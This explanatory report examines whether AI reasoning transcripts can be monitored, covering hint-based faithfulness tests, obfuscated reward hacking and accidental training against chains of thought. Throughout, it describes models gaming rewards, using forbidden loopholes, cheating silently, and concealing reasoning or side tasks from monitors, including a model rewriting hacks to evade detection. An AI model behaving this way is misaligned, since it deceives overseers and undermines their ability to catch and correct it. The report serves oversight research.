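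In his talk, Korbak said that models had already begun using some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it was unclear whether this made monitoring harder. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed tracking legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. So far this premise has held up better than the others. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

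Relying on the chain of thought meant assuming that the model would not leave out the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that even if a model had to write out some of its reasoning to do a hard task, it could write only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stayed in its activations. They also warned that a model might realise that someone was monitoring it and then suppress or disguise its reasoning.

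Early evidence was reassuring. Korbak said that models often couldn't keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought even when told to. He also thought that critics overstated the problem of unfaithful transcripts, because they tested models on tasks too easy to need written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the same inability. Astra has since proved better at controlling its chain of thought, at least when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to evade monitoring, but the 2025 argument had relied partly on models being unable to control their chains of thought.

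**Training doesn't teach it to.** Two of the dangers listed by Korbak and colleagues belong here. One is direct supervision, in which a developer rewards the chain of thought for being short, following a certain style or avoiding offensive content. The other is indirect pressure, which is harder to avoid:

- The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can alter the reasoning too.
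- If the people who rate answers can also see the reasoning, their opinion of it can end up in the reward.
- Developers who use a monitor to find and fix exploitable training tasks leave behind the exploits that the monitor missed. Over many training runs this could favour models whose transcripts give less away.

Even developers who wanted to keep this premise true have struggled to do so. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let automated graders see the reasoning in some training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear loss of monitorability, though OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made similar mistakes. It is harder to avoid blending reasoning with supervised messages, which Pachocki named as one cause of the decline.

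### What the authors asked of developers

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers work out standard ways to measure monitorability and publish the results in system cards, along with the methods and their limits. They also recommended that developers consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The paper accepted that losing some monitorability could be justified, for example if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. It suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, and that one choosing an architecture without a readable chain of thought might explain the decision in the system card. The paper took no position on showing the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems, but showing it to them would also give companies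 legal and reputational reasons to make it look safe.

Developers acted on some of this fairly quickly. By November 2025, Korbak could cite system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that discussed monitorability. In December, OpenAI published a set of evaluations for monitorability.

### How far the view had spread

In January 2026 the idea was taken up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. For example, a developer might reject a new algorithm that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

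The brief goes further than the 2025 statement in places. Korbak and colleagues had only suggested that developers think about a new architecture and document their choice, whereas the Forum stated a preference. The Forum also declined to recommend publishing chains of thought, arguing that outside attention would push companies to sanitise them.

These norms were weak, however. The ones on training and architecture begin with "all else equal", and the brief says that other considerations may override its recommendations. Seven months later, after the first report that Astra used recurrent depth, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (quoted in Kahn). The Forum's wording doesn't really support so strong a charge. "All else equal" arguably allows an exception for a large saving in computing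 power, and OpenAI said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

Companies depended on the chain of thought to different degrees. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic did not rely much on monitorability for the claims in its risk report, so preserving it was not a top priority for the company. OpenAI had bet primarily on monitorability, which helps explain why its decline led OpenAI in particular to call publicly for audits that do not rely on the chain of thought.

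### One layer among several

None of these texts recommended relying on the chain of thought alone. Korbak and colleagues wanted investment in monitoring "only as an addition to existing safety research directions and not as a replacement". They warned that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a transcript with no sign of misbehaviour is not strong evidence of safety, and that monitoring might stop working on more advanced models. In a post introducing the paper, they described monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence. They hoped it would give researchers time to study capable models and practise safety techniques while the problem was still relatively easy.

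They wanted several layers of monitoring whose failures they hoped would be uncorrelated. If two monitors each miss one case in ten and fail independently, both miss only one case in a hundred, but if they fail for the same reason, the second adds nothing. Two monitors that read the same transcript are likely to fail together when the model leaves something out, so a useful second layer needs a different source of evidence. The authors suggested checking whether interpretability tools also picked out the words a monitor treated as important. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that interpretability might one day replace or surpass chain-of-thought monitoring, but was not yet good enough to do so.

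OpenAI's call for auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought therefore extends the 2025 position. The need had become more urgent because the other layers had not developed as fast as the models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the system card, argues that OpenAI has "no promising backup plan" and uses no other white-box techniques. The claim about white-box techniques is fair for OpenAI's audits but overlooks the activation classifiers in its live monitoring. Korbak largely agreed about the lack of a backup while he still worked at OpenAI. In September 2026 he described chain-of-thought monitoring as a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying it "has no good substitute now".

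## Do reasoning transcripts report what drove the answer?

The argument for relying on the chain of thought assumed that a model would not leave out incriminating reasoning. Since 2023, researchers have tested a milder version of this assumption on ordinary exam questions by checking whether the chain of thought mentions something in the prompt that changed the model's answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the answer, and in these experiments it often left out simple ones.

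Many people had assumed that chains of thought were faithful. The 2025 position paper *CoT Is Not Explainability* examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the reasoning text as a way to interpret the model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

### The hint test

Researchers can't read a model's true reasons directly from its network, so they plant a reason and check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

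1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. It switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, a disclosure rate of 25%. In the other 150, it gives other reasons for the new answer.

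The disclosure rate doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. This model followed a hint without mentioning it on 150 of 1,000 questions, or 15%. Another model might change its answer to match the hint on only 20 of those questions and never mention it. Its disclosure rate would be 0%, but it would have silently followed a hint on only 2% of the questions.

Models also change their answers by chance. If asking again without a hint would have moved 40 answers to the hinted option anyway, the hint caused only about 160 switches, and the corrected disclosure rate is 50/160, or about 31%. This effect can be large. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, then got 16 of those right the second time. An early Anthropic test used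 hints that pointed to the correct answers, so it could have counted such changes as silent use of the hint.

### The first experiments

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They put biasing features into prompts, such as example answers that followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The forum essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result ruled out a simple picture in which the question affects the chain of thought, which alone determines the answer.

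In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a model's chain of thought changed its answer. Most of their experiments used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing before the last sentence, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

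In another experiment, researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question said that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share of all the people with at least four is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In that case the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

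How often the answer depended on the chain of thought varied greatly between tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions. Writing one raised the model's accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while the model got 96% of the easier science questions right with or without it. Answers tended to depend more on the text when it improved accuracy, but a set of logic questions was an exception. Those answers depended on the text fairly often, with almost no gain in accuracy.

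Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrased it, which made little difference. They therefore found no sign that this model used the extra tokens for hidden computation or encoded information in its choice of words.

Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that this result came from a single family of proprietary models. The most faithful model was a mid-sized one with 13 billion parameters. A plausible explanation is that more capable models can answer more questions without written reasoning.

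### What reasoning models disclose

The best-known numbers come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes made the models somewhat more faithful, but the improvement levelled off.

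Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking. Reinforcement learning led models to use the hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. OpenAI's coding agents, by contrast, had often written down their plans to cheat. The tasks may explain the difference, since a coding agent has to work out which test to change and how, while a model that finds an answer key only needs to copy a letter.

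Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network. He used 498 questions, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Text hints moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. It did not in the other 3,115, which are about a tenth of all runs with a text hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

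| Hint | What the prompt contained | Acknowledged when it changed the answer (Young) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor favours the option | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that appears to give the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | A note that the automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
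| Unethical information | A claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | Options reordered so that the hinted one is always A | Too few cases |

These models were more open about hints that suggested rule-breaking than about social pressure. An earlier Anthropic test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the opposite. METR reports that the model disclosed a sycophancy hint 60% of the time and a reward-hacking hint 0% of the time. METR also found that small changes in how it presented the hints affected the results.

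Young's results also show that transcripts are useful despite their omissions. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### What counts as disclosure

Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 he used may have changed, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement.

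How faithful a model's reasoning appears depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared different ways of scoring the same transcripts. One method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. On the sycophancy hints, the keyword method counted 883 chains of thought as faithful that Sonnet counted as unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the keyword method and seventh under Sonnet.

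A chain of thought can mention a professor without relying on the professor's opinion, so Sonnet's question seems closer to what we want to know. But answering it takes more judgement. Young concludes that faithfulness rates from studies with different scoring methods can't be meaningfully compared.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful when it omits a hint, because a short narrative can't list everything that happened inside the network. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", since an incomplete account can be accurate in what it includes. But an auditor still needs to know whether the hint changed the answer, and can't find out from the text.

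### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Because planted hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions without them. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and had each model answer every question ten times. A model that consistently answers No to both contradicts itself, which suggests that something other than its stated reasoning influenced at least one of the answers.

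For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered No. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was Yes, but the model still answered No in 63% of runs. In the published example, its stated reason was that "south of" wasn't meaningful for places on different continents.

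GPT-4o-mini showed such contradictions on 13% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from hint tests, which include only runs where the outside influence apparently worked. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated their rates over all pairs, and counted a pair only if the answers were heavily lopsided and matched a wider bias towards Yes or No.

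Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the two wordings might simply lead a model to recall different facts. But they found that activations already partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began, which counts against that explanation. They also found false claims of rigour in mathematics. On one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking reached the right answer after trying a single example for *n* = 2 and claiming, without showing any further work, that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards.

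*Would this change your answer?* (2026) has since reported more varied cases, found by changing prompts and checking whether the answers changed. In some, the chain of thought gave no false reason, but a reader still couldn't have used it to predict what the model did next.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

These experiments test whether the text accurately describes what produced the answer. A safety team may accept less, because it mainly needs to know whether the text is monitorable, meaning that a reader can detect the behaviour that matters.

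*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. For faithfulness, a second model sees the original model's answer and chain of thought, then predicts how the original model would answer a slightly different question. The score depends on how much the chain of thought improves the prediction. For monitorability, the researchers change something that affects the answer, and a monitor has to detect that influence from the chain of thought alone.

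A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. In a hypothetical case from METR, a model can't solve a hard maths problem but has a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false explanation, but any reader could tell that the model didn't genuinely attempt the problem.

A monitor can also miss an error when the text contains what it needs to catch it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models analyse computer code for security flaws. One model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The claim was wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Human reviewers rejected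 the analysis, but a panel of three AI judges accepted it, even though the panel had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

Across 59 such analyses from one model, the panel chose the exact right label 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have achieved by always guessing the most common label. This didn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, because Li and colleagues had also found some evidence that the model's internal representation of the vulnerability affected its verdicts, though not enough to prove the text faithful.

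In a second experiment, a monitor identified which answers had changed after an authority hint, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. To show that the chain of thought contributed to a high monitoring score, researchers need to compare that score with the score of a monitor that can't see the chain of thought.

According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI's monitoring work in 2025 argued for a shift from faithfulness to monitorability. OpenAI's later paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that establishing faithfulness isn't necessary for most practical purposes. This is reasonable for a monitor with a specific target. But an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has more use for a faithful account, because it might reveal a factor nobody thought to test.

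### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

METR published its study in August 2025, partly because people were concluding from the unfaithfulness results that chains of thought were useless for monitoring. The hints in Anthropic's original test were so easy to use that every model METR tested could get the answer from them without writing out any reasoning, so there was little need for the models to mention the hints. METR suspected that models would reveal more of their reasoning if the hints were harder to use.

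Its researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and tested them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers paired the clues with maths problems that the model being tested had failed in all ten attempts. The problems required a number instead of a choice between options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They also estimated how likely the model was to solve each clue without a chain of thought.

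METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model needed written reasoning to use. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. This standard was relaxed enough that the dream example above would pass, because it shows every major step. The models almost always showed their working, but they could misdescribe where an answer came from, and they didn't reliably acknowledge the clue explicitly, even when it was difficult.

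METR then asked OpenAI's o3 to judge whether a model had used a clue, without telling o3 whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. Surprisingly, it caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial. Presumably the right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the reasoning doesn't lead to it. A monitor wouldn't have that advantage when reading a hiring decision, for example, where many answers look plausible.

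The experiment was also rather artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. The runs with clues used a different kind of prompt from the runs without them, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. METR calls clue use a "rather strained" analogy for dangerous behaviour and says it didn't set out to prove that chains of thought are reliable in real settings.

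Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in parallel, with different models. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished chains of thought that justify an answer the model has already reached from those that do part of the computation. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, describes the team's experiment with Google's Gemini models. The models often followed simple hints, which gave away the answer, without saying so. When a complex hint required a calculation, they chose the answer it pointed to about as often as they did with no hint, and when they followed the hint, the calculation appeared in the text.

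Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One of his complex hints numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the correct option as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. With simple hints, silent following exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 to 38 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points.

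This was a small study of 60 questions per model, published on a forum. It also can't distinguish models that are unable to follow a complex hint silently from models that could but won't. But it suggests that DeepMind's finding wasn't limited to the Gemini models of 2025.

Dhoot also found that models differ in when they need written reasoning. Most of the 11 models needed a chain of thought to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't. As models improve, they may therefore be able to do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. For now, they often show their working even when they don't have to. In the tests with calculated hints, no model concealed its use of the hint in more than 30% of the cases where it followed one, even when it could have done the calculation silently. Dhoot thinks this habit may come from training and could disappear if developers optimised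 models against monitors.

### When needing the text is not enough

DeepMind's argument seems to imply that a chain of thought becomes informative once a model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* by giving Qwen3-8B patient records and asking it to choose a diagnosis from ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it couldn't have settled on the answer beforehand.

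They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and generated many new answers. If *p*₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and *p*₀ the share without it, then the fact influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. Then *R* = 0.1/0.5, so the fact influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. If only 2% of the chains of thought included an acknowledgment of using the fact, the monitorability score would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that at least 20% included one.

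The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never reported either influence in its chain of thought. It needed to write out its reasoning to make the diagnosis, but it could use the patient's sex without mentioning it.

One possible explanation was that the model considered the patient's sex only at the end, after writing out its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the patient's sex at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence had come through the reasoning, although the text did not report it.

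These results are compatible with METR's and DeepMind's. A model needs several steps to use a difficult clue, and those steps appear in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become monitorable when the property of interest itself requires enough consecutive steps, but they haven't tested this. The models they studied had at most 31 billion parameters, and the influences were harmless.

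### What a transcript is worth as evidence

How much a clean transcript proves depends on how often a bad run would have produced an incriminating one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model misbehaved in a run. The numbers are again invented, but the detection rates resemble those found by Chen and colleagues and METR. If the misbehaviour needs no written reasoning, the transcript might reveal it 25% of the time, while innocent runs might produce incriminating transcripts 1% of the time. A clean transcript then lowers the probability of misbehaviour only from 20% to about 16%, while an incriminating one raises it to about 86%.

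If the misbehaviour requires written planning and the text reveals it 99% of the time, a clean transcript lowers the probability of misbehaviour to about 0.3%, and an incriminating one raises it to about 96%. Incriminating text is strong evidence whether or not the misbehaviour requires written planning. The value of clean text depends much more on that requirement, and it also falls if training has taught the model to conceal its plans.

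The 1% figure applies only if someone has read the passage and checked that it describes a real intention. An automatic flag is weaker evidence. METR's detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue, so if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, about 39 out of 40 flags would be false alarms. A confession of bad intent may also misstate the model's motive, but the auditor would still have good reason to investigate.

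Unfaithfulness therefore matters more when auditors are looking for simple misbehaviour than for complex misbehaviour. METR expects complex misbehaviour, such as planned sabotage, to be easy to detect in the chain of thought. It makes no such claim for simple behaviour, and its examples include sycophancy, considering protected characteristics when reviewing a CV, and acting slightly differently during evaluations. Alignment audits look for both kinds, and for the simple kind auditors need other evidence even if developers keep the chain of thought as readable as it was in 2025.

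## What happens when training depends on what the transcript says?

As far as anyone knows, nobody trained the models in the hint tests to leave the hints out of their reasoning. But training can also teach a model to omit information from its reasoning, as OpenAI showed in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues.

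Baker and colleagues reduced the coding agent's reward when their GPT-4o monitor flagged its transcript. The agent cheated less, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes how such training can also teach a model to continue an undesirable behaviour while making it harder to detect in the transcript. Baker and colleagues called this obfuscated reward hacking.

Once the verdict on the transcript counts towards the reward, the developer can no longer judge the agent's honesty from the number of flags alone. That number can fall because the agent has become honest or because it has stopped writing down what would be flagged.

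### Why the statement goes before the behaviour

An agent can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by leaving its plan to cheat out of the transcript. Working honestly earns it less reward whenever honest work fails more often than the cheat does. If the agent can carry out the cheat without writing the plan down, it can keep cheating with no loss of reward.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this plays out. An agent starts by working honestly in 50% of its attempts, cheating with a written plan in 49%, and cheating silently in 1%. Honest work succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. A cheat always earns 1, unless a monitor reads the plan and cancels the reward. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the share *s* of each strategy after an amount of training *k* depends on its starting share and its average reward *R*:

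*s*(*k*) ∝ *s*(0) × e^(*kR*)

| | Honest | Cheats and says so | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| No penalty, *k* = 5 | 7.6% | 90.6% | 1.8% |
| No penalty, *k* = 10 | 0.7% | 97.3% | 2.0% |
| Penalty, *k* = 5 | 75.5% | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| Penalty, *k* = 10 | 25.2% | 0.2% | 74.7% |

Halfway through training, cheating has fallen from 50% of attempts to about 25%, and the monitor flags only 6%, so the penalty seems to be working. By the end, the agent cheats in 75% of attempts, and the monitor flags almost none of them. Without the penalty, the agent would have cheated even more, but its transcript would nearly always have shown the cheating, and someone could have noticed that the tasks were broken.

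A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would only make the open cheating disappear faster. The outcome depends on whether silent cheating earns more reward than honest work. If honest work always succeeded, silent cheating would level off at about 2% of attempts. It would die out if the agent needed a written plan to cheat successfully and usually failed without one. The risk is therefore greatest for simple misbehaviour, which is also where transcripts were least informative in the hint experiments. Real training is more complicated, since a network that learns honesty on one task may carry it over to others.

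Anthropic seems to have followed the same logic when it trained Claude Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic describes new training environments that penalised the model for behaviour such as giving itself extra access or deleting files to get around an obstacle. The model was rewarded only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task, because rewarding task completion could have encouraged more covert versions of the same behaviour.

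Anthropic also tested how well Mythos Preview could disguise reward hacks. It gave the model transcripts containing hacks that Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught, and asked it to rewrite them to make detection less likely. With one attempt, the rewrites lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still triggered enough flags to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts per transcript and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

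That test involved no training, but reinforcement learning also gives a model many attempts with feedback, far more than 50. Anthropic considers 50 attempts unrealistically hard on the monitor because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. That reasoning is fair as long as monitoring stays separate from training, but developers have found such separation difficult to maintain.

### Rewards on the answer can also change the reasoning

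Training can change a model's chain of thought even if no grader sees it, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers that graders reward. This is called spillover, and Redwood Research suspects it has affected Anthropic's models more than any accident has.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the chain of thought. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output, and sometimes reasons in the output, where graders can see it. Anthropic describes something similar in Mythos Preview, which occasionally wrote text that looked like reasoning in messages to users. Training those messages to be user-friendly may have made the real reasoning more user-friendly too, and less likely to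 mention a secret.

Greenblatt expects such pressure mainly to change what a model tends to write down when it doesn't have to, not to give it a new ability to do hard reasoning without writing it down. If he is right, a complicated sabotage plan would still show up in the text, but a passing remark about a motive might not.

There is little direct experimental evidence on these indirect effects. In one relevant study, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the Model Transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute, told open-weight models about loopholes in a coding environment and explicitly asked the models not to use them. The models learned to use the loopholes anyway during reinforcement learning. Their reasoning matched their actions in one run but not in another, which included a KL penalty.

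A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from the version that training started with. Developers use it to keep a model from collapsing into strange text that happens to score well. With *π* for the model in training, *π*₀ for the original and *β* for the strength of the penalty, the reward for a piece of text *x* becomes:

*R*(*x*) − *β* log(*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*))

When *x* includes the chain of thought, the model loses reward for reasoning that the original model would hardly ever have written. Suppose the original, when told to leave a loophole alone, would write "I'll use it anyway" once in 10,000 attempts. A trained model that writes this nearly every time loses about *β* × ln(10,000), or 9.2*β*, in reward. The hack earns the same reward whatever the reasoning says, so the model may get more reward overall by cheating while writing more ordinary-looking reasoning, even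 though no grader has judged the reasoning's content.

That mechanism is plausible but not established. A hack that follows innocent reasoning may also be very improbable under the original model, and the penalty applies to that too, so the theory doesn't clearly predict which transcript training would favor. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs in what they call a small set of follow-up experiments, and two runs can differ by chance.

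Pressure can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that earlier Claude models had written. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. It also says filters with access to the chain of thought screened some of the inherited transcripts. Such a filter doesn't penalise anything, but the new model isn't trained on the examples it removes.

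These channels are hard to close because they are part of normal model development. Pachocki's account of the decline in 2026 includes one of them, the mixing of reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise.

### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic's policy is not to train against the chain of thought, but reward calculations have used it several times. The first known case was Claude Opus 4. According to Redwood, the oversight signal had access to that model's reasoning because Anthropic had been unclear internally about whether to prevent this. Later, a technical error exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward calculation. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but they were concentrated near the end of training, when they could still have influenced the finished model.

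The April 2026 risk update disclosed a larger error. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by what people are likely to prefer. The affected episodes came from three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

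Anthropic said it didn't know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or at keeping secrets. One result from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, was consistent with this. Earlier models had almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. A second side-task test, Minimal-LinuxBench, showed no consistent change from Claude Opus.

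Anthropic got a more reassuring result when it replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model's performance didn't suffer, so it wasn't using a private code that depended on the exact wording. But a model that left an awkward fact out of its reasoning would also pass this test.

Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's revised estimates for several models. The last column here, calculated from those estimates, shows the chance that a reviewer who checked 100 random episodes would have found at least one with exposed reasoning.

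| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% Anthropic gave in April. The August estimates count exposed episodes "that were trained on", which may explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz describes the August estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, "only to discover additional sources".

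Anthropic had also become more pessimistic about the damage. According to Mowshowitz, it now believes the exposure substantially harmed the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as seen in SHADE-Arena, although it found no sign that the reasoning had become more unfaithful. Both findings can be true, because a model may be better at keeping a side task out of its text when asked without giving false reasons in ordinary work.

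It's harder to say how much of the SHADE-Arena result the leaks caused. Mythos Preview had more exposure than Opus 4.6, but it was also much more capable, and more capable models may be better at keeping secrets. Separating the two effects would require training a second copy of the model in the same way but without the leaks.

Redwood criticized the damage to any one model less than the processes that allowed the same kind of mistake to happen again. It argued that auditing 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. This assumes that the person checking knew to look for exposed reasoning, which Redwood thought might not have been clear. Redwood also suggested an automatic check, in which a developer changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode and sees whether the reward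 changes.

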